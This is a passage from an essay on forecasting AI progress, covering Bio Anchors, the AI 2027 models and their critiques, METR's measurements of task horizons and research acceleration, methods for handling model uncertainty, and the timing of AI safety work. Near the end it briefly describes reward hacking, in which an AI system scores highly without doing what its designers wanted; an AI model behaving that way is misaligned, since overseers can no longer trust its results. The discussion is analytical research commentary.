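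The dispute over the anchors should become easier to judge. At the measured rate, effective compute passed the lifetime anchor's 10²⁸ in about 2025, and no AI system of that year had an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. Effective compute would reach the short-horizon anchor around 2029 and the medium-horizon anchor around 2031. If it continues to grow at this rate well past both without any such impact, either the estimated requirement was too low or compute was the wrong thing to measure.

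### Computation after training

The LessWrong reply also argues that the change Yudkowsky expected has already happened. Since about 2024, developers have improved their models' answers by using much more test-time compute, the computation a model does while working on a problem, often by having it write out long chains of reasoning. Bio Anchors counts only training compute. The reply estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. It attributes much of the recent speed-up to test-time compute.

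Cotra's model has no variable for test-time compute. But that omission cannot explain why its growth rates were too low, because the measured figure of 10.7 covers only training compute and the efficiency of training.

How much leaving out test-time compute changes the forecast date depends on whether the gain from it happens once or keeps growing. One LessWrong commenter estimated the gain at about two years of progress, after which the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people. A one-off gain equal to a hundredfold increase in training compute brings the date forward by two years at the measured growth rate and by five at Cotra's. If test-time compute instead keeps multiplying what models can do each year, leaving it out has the same effect as using the wrong growth rate, and the model's structure was at fault as well as its numbers.

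### A date still in the future

Nobody can score the forecast yet, because 2031 and 2052 are both still in the future. Alexander's evidence that the corrected model works is that its answer resembles what well-informed people now expect. This checks the model against people's judgement rather than actual outcomes, and some of those people formed their views partly from Bio Anchors and its successors.

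Even an early arrival of transformative AI would be a single event. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of it before 2030. Yudkowsky offered few numbers, but Alexander recalled in an earlier essay, *Biological Anchors* (2022), that Yudkowsky once gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. On those odds, Yudkowsky gave arrival before 2030 about six times as much probability as Cotra did, and she gave no arrival by then nearly twice as much as he did.

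## Do more detailed models of AI progress forecast better?

There is no sign so far that more detailed models forecast better. Since Bio Anchors, forecasters have built models with many more components, including the effect of AI on AI research. The largest has 33 parameters, and models with eight and three parameters give similar forecasts. Nobody can score these models yet, because the main dates they forecast are still ahead. Most of those dates are less than ten years away, although the slower simulations extend into the 2050s.

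### The curve behind AI 2027

Several of these models start from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, such as 80%. That length is the model's task time horizon, which is unrelated to how far ahead a forecast looks. In early 2025 the best 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster since 2024.

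In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over all of a leading company's coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. Its forecasters supported the dates with two models. The simpler one extended METR's trend until it reached the level of a "superhuman coder", and in a large share of its simulations each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one takes d times as long as the last, n doublings take

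T(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = T(1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

Going from 15 minutes to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 13 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all 13 take 34 months when each doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, 59 months when each takes the same time, and 110 months when each takes 1.1 times as long.

A computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized this curve in June 2025. When d is below 1, the doublings take at most T/(1 − d) in total, which is 45 months here. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The physicist also fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's 11 data points. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other gave a horizon of only a few months of work.

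In another check, titotal ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI help, which makes no sense. The cause was a bug. The forecasters put the speed-up from AI at 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 for a superhuman coder. For the halfway point, their code took the geometric mean of those numbers, 3.06, when they had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and add 1, which gives 1.87. Fixing this made the median date nine months later. All the corrections that titotal and another critic prompted, plus a few of the forecasters' own, moved it from August 2027 to November 2029.

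The forecasters defended the curve itself by arguing that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, so if such an AI is possible, horizons must eventually grow faster than any exponential. They also argued that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should lengthen the first doubling to match. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps to choose d or to decide when the curve should start to bend. More broadly, they argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

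### Thirty-three parameters

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced both earlier models. It has three stages. The first forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all of a leading company's coding. It extends METR's trend as a function of effective compute, accounting for slower growth in chips and staff and for the help AI gives researchers. The second covers research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments, until AI matches the best human researcher. The third forecasts how fast AI improves once people no longer contribute.

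With the central parameter values of Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, the extra detail moved the forecast date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change from the AI 2027 model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New parameter estimates, mostly for the time horizon trend | 1 year |
| Less help from AI before it can do all coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
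| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year |

The second row includes a correction for diminishing returns, which the old model had left out by assuming that software never gets harder to improve. Most of the shift came from better modelling and little from new data, so the omissions in the 2025 model had greatly affected its forecast. This doesn't show that the later date is more accurate, and the modellers themselves moved to earlier dates within months.

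They also say that only some of the 33 parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. One of those values is d. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who studied the model closely, found that changing d alone could move the date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, tried d = 1 with all his other values unchanged and got 2034 instead of 2029. Estimating the other 32 parameters more precisely would not remove the uncertainty that d creates.

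### Eight parameters

Kwa built a smaller model in about 15 hours and described it in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026. It has two equations:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · [ln(C · S) − ln E])

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is the rate at which it rises. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when AI can do half the tasks, the same staff can put twice as much effort into the other half. The exponents α and ζ measure how strongly progress responds to labour and to compute, and β measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.

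In the second equation, C · S is effective compute and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and v sets how fast the share rises. At the midpoint of Kwa's range for v, effective compute has to grow 17-fold to raise the share f from 50% to 73%.

A rough calculation shows where the date comes from. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25–50% of the tasks in January 2026. Starting from the middle of that range, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold for AI to do 99% of them. Software was improving fivefold a year and compute was growing 2.6-fold, or 13-fold together, so this would take 5.7 years, until September 2031. Cotra used essentially the same calculation. In Kwa's simulations, compute growth slows after 2029 and software gets harder to improve, and the median is late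 2032.

To get down to eight parameters, Kwa removed or changed these features:

- The task time horizon is gone, and d with it.
- The smaller model has no separate variable for research taste, so it can't forecast what happens after AI takes over research.
- AI approaches 100% of the tasks but never reaches it, whereas in the larger model it eventually does all coding.
- More work on one task can't make up for too little on another.
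- Tasks that AI can do never hold up the rest.
- Unlimited compute could produce unlimited progress, which the larger model rules out.

Most of these are deliberately cautious and move the date later, though the last moves it earlier. Kwa wanted something easier to understand, and thought the time horizon was too poorly defined for anyone to determine d. Computing power was not the obstacle, since the larger model runs on a public website.

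Kwa concluded that the larger model's results are "fairly robust to simplifications". The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kwa took his parameter ranges from other timeline models and from asking around, and his path for compute after 2030 imitates the larger model's. Two models with similar inputs should give similar dates, and both could be wrong. But the comparison suggests that research taste and most of the larger model's other additions have little effect on the date when AI takes over most AI research. A forecaster still needs the larger model to predict what happens in the year after that.

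Only two parameters, β and v, change the small model's forecast much. Setting β to 0.9, near the pessimistic end of its range, moves the date to 2034. A slow enough v can push it past 2036, but only if effective compute must grow more than 37-fold to take f from 50% to 73%. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a large exception, because neither model's equations give the probability of a stall.

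### Three parameters

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published an even smaller model. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If uplift is now u, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, and the gain (u − 1) doubles every D months, the wait is

D · log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Kokotajlo's central values of u = 2, D = 5 and U = 20 give 21 months, or about May 2028. The full model gives similar results. Using its figure of 32 for the threshold U adds less than four months, so the threshold has little effect on the forecast.

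The present uplift matters much more, and nobody knows it well. Staff at the AI developer Anthropic estimated their uplift at about 4 in an internal survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04, from a METR study, would lengthen it to 44 months.

The group also ran the full model with three measures for estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive: time horizons, uplift and the revenue of AI companies. All three gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for more confidence. This agreement is some evidence, but the measures feed into the same underlying model, and the forecasters acknowledge that they may have chosen inputs that favoured their existing views.

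### A short record

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it is so specific. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people definite hypotheses to test, even if each one is unlikely.

The forecasters graded themselves in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Measured quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, though averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace. Some examples:

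| Prediction for 2025 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June | October |

The best score when they made the prediction was 72%, so progress on that test was only about a fifth of what they had expected. By August 2026 they estimated that overall progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75% of that pace, the scenario's Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. This assumes that real progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, even when the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027.

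In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to later dates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the two had shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also cut his estimate of the horizon that an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, after seeing what a new Anthropic model could do. Three months of new evidence reversed much of the delay that the bigger model had introduced.

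### Judgement without a model

Forecasters who relied on judgement have mostly underestimated progress in AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants. It has since been able to score 38 of the questions, and participants had underestimated AI progress. *AI 2027* moderately overestimated progress in 2025.

The institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives much later dates than the models do. The institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on short-range questions) when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at almost all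 cognitive tasks was less than two and a half years away.

Part of that gap exists because the two groups answered different questions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has given dates on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, while the panel had to allow for governments or companies slowing it down. Forecasts also depend on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey, the median forecast from AI academics was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The 69-year difference between the answers to these two similar questions is more than three times the effect of d in the 33-parameter model.

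### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Models of this kind depend on a feedback loop that Bio Anchors left out, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Kwa's equation represents this loop with the term (1 / (1 − f))^α, where f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. If AI can do 99% of the tasks, human effort on each remaining task rises a hundredfold. But researchers are still short of compute for experiments, so research output rises only about 1.6 to 5 times across Kwa's range for α.

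The best measurement of the loop so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other developers are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

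These figures allow a rough test of the eight-parameter model. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, AI has made research output about 1.8 times as large. Even at the top of Kwa's range for α, AI would have to be doing 81% of research tasks to have that effect. His midpoint values give about 55% for October 2026, and his fastest ones about 79%. The lower figure of 1.4 would require only 55%, in line with his midpoint. So the model fits METR's estimate for all developers but is hard to reconcile with the one for Anthropic alone. Either AI was already doing more of the research at Anthropic than even Kwa's fastest values imply, or human effort matters more than his range for α allows, or scores on well-specified tasks have improved faster than real research has.

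By contrast, Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Kwa's equation describes this situation, in which the work that still needs people determines the speed of progress. But in an interview published the following month, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

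Surveying staff is an easier way to measure uplift, but a poor one. In Anthropic's surveys, estimated coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. In METR's randomised trial, open-source developers took longer to complete their tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

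Uplift was also one of the quantities on which *AI 2027* looked furthest behind schedule in August 2026. The scenario had AI speeding up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. Three months later, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read METR's result as several months ahead of the scenario (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Progress may have sped up, but the two assessments also rest on different measurements. Uplift, the input that matters most to these models, is still uncertain enough that the same forecast can look behind schedule in August and ahead of schedule in November.

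### What can a short-range score show?

Kwa wanted to backtest his model on data from before 2026, but thinks it isn't feasible. AI did very little of the research before 2025, so f was close to zero and almost any value of α would fit the data equally well. Adding parameters doesn't help when a cause is missing from the data, because the data can't determine their values either. Running a model backwards can still expose mistakes, as titotal's check did.

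Scoring a model's forecasts for the next year or two is a good test of its growth rates, because an error as large as Bio Anchors' is visible within a year.

Short-range scores are much worse at revealing the shape of a curve. Take a horizon that starts at 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months, and compare d = 1 with d = 0.9:

| Months ahead | Horizon if d = 1 | Horizon if d = 0.9 |
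|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |

After one year the two forecasts differ by about 20%, which measurement error could easily hide, so a forecaster using either curve would have earned almost the same score. After three years, AI can do a week and a half of work under one forecast and about five years of work under the other.

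The modellers' rule of thumb is that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has, and they would not confidently extend METR's trend for thirty years. That trend starts in 2019, so the rule supports extending it into the early 2030s.

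## How should a forecaster allow for what a model leaves out?

A model's probability takes for granted that the model is right. A forecaster who doubts this can combine it with a second probability, for the case in which the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the rule. If X is the event and A means that the argument behind the forecast is sound, then

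P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of X given that A is true.

Suppose a model gives an event a 5% chance of happening by 2040. The forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that the model's structure is seriously wrong, and would put the event's probability at 25% in that case. The total is 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.11, or 11%. More than two-thirds of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so refining the model changes the total only a little. Lowering the model's figure from 5% to 1%, for example, would reduce the total only to 8.2%. The correction can also lower a forecast. If the model gave 90% instead of 5%, the total would be 70.5%.

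Ord and colleagues considered tiny risks of catastrophe, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Suppose a safety report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They thought the correction would hardly matter for moderate probabilities, and might turn 10% into 10.001%, but that holds only if a flaw is very unlikely, which is hard to believe of a simplified model used to forecast decades ahead.

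### Where the 30% and the 25% could come from

A forecaster can estimate the chance that a model is flawed from the record of similar work. Ord and colleagues used retractions of medical papers. One statistical estimate is that journals would retract 0.1–1% of papers if all journals received the same scrutiny as the top ones, though many serious errors never lead to a retraction. For a forecasting model, the record of similar models is a better guide. Three of the 17 old warming projections that Hausfather and colleagues checked were inconsistent with observations even after allowing for wrong inputs. That suggests a chance of about 18% for models of that kind. Global temperature is easy to project, so the chance may be higher for other quantities.

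The 25% has to come from outside the model. It could come from a model with different assumptions, the frequency of similar past events, or the judgement of people who know what the model omits.

Critics call such numbers guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong, or the risk if it is. They are writing about human extinction caused by AI, for which they see no comparable past events. They also show that a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks would be hard to catch. If a forecaster knew the true probability of every event but never gave a figure below 1%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts, scored under one common rule, to detect the exaggeration.

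This is a good reason not to present 11% as a measurement, but going back to 5% would set the chance of a structural error to zero, which is also a guess and almost certainly too low. Suppose the chance of a structural error is between 10% and 50%, and the event's probability if there is one is also between 10% and 50%. The event's overall probability then lies between 5.5% and 27.5%. A forecaster can publish both the model's figure and the corrected one, along with the two guesses, so that readers can substitute their own. The essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* similarly recommends separating what someone's own analysis implies from what they believe all things considered.

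### Forecasts that nobody can check repeatedly

Thompson and Smith (2019), in *Escape from model-land*, describe an imaginary world, "model-land", in which people judge models only against other models and take their output at face value. How a forecaster can get out of model-land depends on the task. In "weather-like" tasks, such as forecasting tomorrow's oil price, the forecaster can compare hundreds of forecasts from the same method with what happened. In "climate-like" tasks, such as forecasting how the euro would respond if Greece left it, a method may make only one forecast, or the outcome may arrive long after the model is no longer used. Nearly all forecasts for ten years or more ahead are climate-like.

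When forecasts can be checked repeatedly against outcomes, as in weather forecasting, their record shows when to stop using a model. Weather models can simulate a date a year from now, but the result is less informative than the usual range of temperatures for that date. Thompson and Smith would rather discard a model in that situation, even if it is the best available.

For climate-like tasks they rely on expert judgement about how the model's output relates to the real world, informed by how well the model reproduces the past. For example, in its 2013 report the IPCC took the range that contained the central 90% of model results for global temperature in 2100, and judged that there was only about a two-thirds chance that the real temperature would fall inside it. By the formula above, this implies a 26% chance that the models are seriously wrong, even if the real temperature would never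 fall inside the range when they are. If it would still fall inside half the time, the chance is 58%. By comparison, a 30% chance that a model of the economy or of AI research is seriously wrong looks modest.

Thompson and Smith argue that taking a model's output at face value amounts to an expert judgement that its structure is perfect. Many central banks' models before 2008 had no financial sector, so no parameter values could produce a banking collapse in them.

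However, expert judgement is hard to test in climate-like tasks. Nobody can check the IPCC's two-thirds figure until 2100, and some of the experts behind it had worked on the models they were judging. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of how researchers estimate extinction risks, describes one remedy, which is to ask experts questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. This method has outperformed simple averaging in several studies, but experts who do well on checkable questions may not do well on unprecedented ones.

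### Changing the structure as well as the parameters

Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's assumptions to see how far the forecast moves. Forecasters often change only the parameter values. In DICE's damage equation, raising or lowering ψ by a fifth puts the damage from 6 degrees of warming between 6.7% and 10.1% of output. The version of the equation that cubes warming gives 16.8%, so a forecaster who varied only ψ would report a range that excludes a plausible alternative.

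This check covers only the structures that somebody thinks of trying. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4–8 megatons. The bomb released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. According to Ord and colleagues, the model left out the decay of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. The designers understood the relevant physics and could have included it. But when Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20–40 million years old, he could not have included the heat from radioactivity, because nobody yet knew about it. The true age is more than a hundred times the top of that range.

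A forecaster also can't turn the results from alternative model structures into a probability by counting them. If four out of five structures give a late date, that doesn't make a late date 80% likely. Thompson and Smith note that a probability distribution over parameters has a clear meaning because parameters are numbers, but it is not at all clear how to spread probability over every possible set of equations.

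### Replacing fixed values with distributions

A model that uses a single value for each input can make an outcome look almost impossible when it is only somewhat unlikely, which is partly why Bio Anchors gave early dates such a low probability. Suppose something will happen once a quantity has grown a hundredfold. At 20% growth a year, that takes 25 years. If growth is equally likely to be 10%, 20% or 30%, it takes 48, 25 or 18 years, and the chance that it happens within 20 years rises from zero to a third.

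Forecasters still need a basis for the distributions they choose. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza could start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, but their different inputs produced results more than ten million times apart. Forecasters must also decide how inputs move together. If two developments each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If one cause drives both, that chance could be 10%.

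Putting a distribution over a model's inputs doesn't test the model's structure. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, used distributions to estimate the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. Readers commenting on the forum version disputed the use of the geometric mean to pool different people's estimates. The choice of average matters a lot when estimates are far apart. For 1%, 10% and 50%, the ordinary average is about 20%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is about 8%.

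### Averaging several models

Averaging works well when models make independent errors, because some are too high where others are too low. Models of the same thing usually share data, methods and simplifications. If N models are unbiased and equally accurate, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, then their average is only as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent models. With 28 models and a correlation of 0.6, this comes to 1.6. Adding more models can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 1.7.

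Forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States show roughly this pattern. Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, report that an average of 28 models had 34% less error than a no-change forecast, compared with 33% less for the best single model and 13% less for the typical model. Averaging therefore removed about 24% of a typical model's error, which was useful because nobody knew beforehand which model would be best. If the models' errors had been independent and unbiased, averaging would have removed about 81%. In a related set of forecasts, the correlation between models' errors was about 0.60, for which the formula gives a reduction of 22%.

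Averaging forecasts gains almost nothing when they come from copies of one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 language models to estimate unfamiliar quantities. Averaging 30 answers from the same model typically cut the error by 1.7%, whereas it would have cut the error by 74–79% if the answers had been unbiased. When copies of a model debated their answers, their disagreement fell by 93% but the shared error hardly changed. Forecasters who read one another's work may also come to agree without becoming more accurate.

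Climate scientists have run into the same problem. Jewson and Hawkins (2009), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, concluded that the spread of a leading group of climate models probably understated the uncertainty, because the models shared defects. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) criticizes a statistical method that implied forecasters could reach any precision just by adding models. The average of several models can also be biased. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, the average of a recent generation of models warmed about 25% faster than the real world over the past 55 years, because some of the models responded too strongly to carbon dioxide.

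### Testing on unfamiliar conditions

A model can match the data it was fitted to for the wrong reasons, so it helps to test it on conditions unlike those in the data, as economists did with the four tests of DICE's climate equations. In Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022), climate scientists report that many of the "hot" models, which project the most warming, reproduced past temperatures poorly, and that those tested on the last ice age had trouble simulating it. The IPCC therefore gave these models less weight, and its projections of warming by 2100 came out 15–29% lower than the plain average of all the models.

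Researchers who want similar results can discard any model that warms by less than 1.4 degrees or more than 2.2 degrees by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, which removes about 40% of the models. The scientists would still use the hot models to study the worst cases, because they think there is a more than 5% chance that the climate is as sensitive as those models imply.

The ice age was colder than today, so a model that simulates it well could still be wrong about a hotter world. Sometimes the record contains no suitable conditions. For example, models in which AI speeds up AI research cannot be tested on the years before 2025, when AI did very little of it. And if modellers adjust a model until it passes a test, they are fitting the model to the test. Thompson and Smith built their own forecasting systems to display a "purple light" when users should not interpret the model as usual.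 A model can detect that it has entered a state it has never been in before, but this doesn't show what the right forecast would be.

### Do wide ranges make forecasts useless?

Allowing for what a model leaves out does not always widen the forecast range. Giving less weight to the hot models lowered the IPCC's projections and narrowed their range. Forecasters who allow for everything a model might omit could end up saying that anything can happen, and widening a range without evidence makes a forecast worse. For example, the random walk's 68% ranges for growth and inflation were too wide, since they contained 98% of outcomes.

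Statisticians have debated how to allow for missing answers in surveys. Suppose 80% of people answer a survey and 60% of those say yes. If nothing is known about the other 20%, the true share lies between 48% and 68%, however many people the survey covers. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts that the statistician William Cochran and two colleagues proposed a worst-case analysis of this kind in 1954. Cochran later played it down because the ranges it gave were too wide to be useful. Manski replies that researchers must add assumptions to get a narrower range, and that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible.

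The same reasoning applies to the 11% forecast. A forecaster who accepts the 30% chance of a flaw but refuses to guess the 25% can still say that the probability lies between 3.5% and 33.5%. If a precaution costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent, it is worth taking at any probability above 1%, so the whole range supports it. If it costs a tenth of the loss, it is worth taking only above 10%, which falls inside the range, so it would be worth finding out more about what the model omits.

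When several models fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Manski knows of no serious reason to think that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and recommends making the decision without choosing a model. One method, minimax regret, is to work out how far each option falls short of the best one under each model, then pick the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Suppose a town is planning a sea wall, and two models of sea-level rise fit the past equally well. The table gives invented costs in millions of pounds, including flood damage.

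| Option | Cost if the sea rises a little | Cost if it rises a lot | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Low wall | 20 | 65 | 20 |
| High wall | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The low wall is the minimax regret choice, and under either model it is at most 20 million pounds worse than the best option. A planner who began by choosing one model would never build it, because it is not the best option under either.

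The answer depends on which models the planner includes. ResilienceLinks' *Climate Change* summarises the IPCC's position that unlikely outcomes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, cannot be ruled out and belong in risk assessment. Suppose the planner adds a collapse that would cost 1,000 million pounds with no wall, 400 million with the low wall and 100 million with the high one. The minimax-regret choice is then the high wall, whether the chance of a collapse is one in ten or one in a million, so the planner still has to judge which models are plausible enough to include.

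## Which AI safety work is worth planning decades ahead?

The AI safety work most worth planning decades ahead is work that stays useful whatever form AI takes, such as building research fields, training people and setting up institutions. Technical work on a particular kind of AI system is harder to plan, because its value depends on forecasts with a poor record. But powerful AI may arrive before slow work becomes useful.

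### What gains from an early start

Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped develop the rule for models that may be unsound, set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential.

Ord's argument for waiting is that we see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may discover that a different part of the problem mattered more, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Later tools might also have made the work much easier. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

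Some work is more valuable if done early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains most from changing course soon, and people who learn a skill early have longer to use it. Growth also compounds. Money that earns 3% a year after inflation doubles in about 23 years, and a movement that grows by 20% a year is six times as large after ten. Ord guessed that an early hour spent persuading others to join could produce a hundred hours of later work. But a movement that grows too fast may lose its core values or collapse.

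Some research also has to be done in sequence, which is a reason to start early. Ord was least sure of this reason, because the business examples suggested lead times of a couple of years at most.

Ord later added to the essay an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt for doing some direct research early. If powerful AI comes soon, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra person matters more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers will have spent 1,000 working years on a problem if AI arrives early and 50,000 if it arrives late, and that each doubling of the total helps equally. An extra year of work then matters 50 times as much in the early case. Even if the early case has only a 10% chance, a year spent preparing for it has more than five times the expected value of a year spent preparing for the late one.

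### How the early plans aged

Technical plans from the mid-2010s have had mixed results. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, published a research agenda about the logic and decision-making of idealised reasoning machines. The agenda predated large language models, and its mathematics has found little use in training them. Ten years later the institute shifted its focus to policy and communication because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Some of its concepts lasted better than its mathematics, such as "corrigibility", a term AI developers still use for a system's willingness to let people correct it.

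Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) describes how the picture of the danger from AI has changed. In the older picture, a single program rewrote its own code until it became superintelligent, so people had to specify human values perfectly before starting it. In the current picture, thousands of researchers work alongside AI systems that gradually take over more of the research, and people can step in when something goes wrong. Current models also reason in human language, so researchers can read much of their thinking, which Ord says earlier thinkers would have found miraculous.

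Other early work has remained relevant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) listed problems such as "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers now see this regularly. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having people compare pairs of video clips. Five years later, OpenAI used the same basic method to train ChatGPT. Both projects started from the machine learning systems of their day, which suggests that nearsightedness is less of a problem for research on systems that already exist.

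Field-building has also had successes. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord recalls not knowing what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they first met ten years earlier. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice.

These cases fit the 2014 essay fairly well, but they are few and were chosen with hindsight. People remember the fields that grew, and there is no list of the fields that people tried and failed to start in 2014.

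### Can short-range forecasts replace long-range ones?

A planner who can change course may not need accurate long-range forecasts. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, built a model to find out how much forecasts at different distances are worth. In each period, a decision-maker chooses a number X, such as the amount of a flood defence to maintain. The ideal amount, θ, keeps changing. The loss in each period is

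½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)²

The first term is the penalty for having the wrong amount, and the second is the penalty for changing it, scaled by α. Squaring makes sudden changes worse than gradual ones. A single move of 10 units adds a penalty of 50α, but ten moves of one unit add only 5α in total, so early warning is valuable.

Every period brings new forecasts of all future values of θ. The best rule is

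new X = a · (previous X) + b₀μ₀ + b₁μ₁ + b₂μ₂ + …

where μ₀ is the best estimate of θ now, μ₁ the estimate for the next period, and so on. The weights add up to one. If α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and the decision-maker discounts each period by 5%, then a is 0.58 and b₀ is 0.19. Each later weight is 55% of the one before, so the forecast for ten periods ahead gets about a four-hundredth of the weight of the current estimate.

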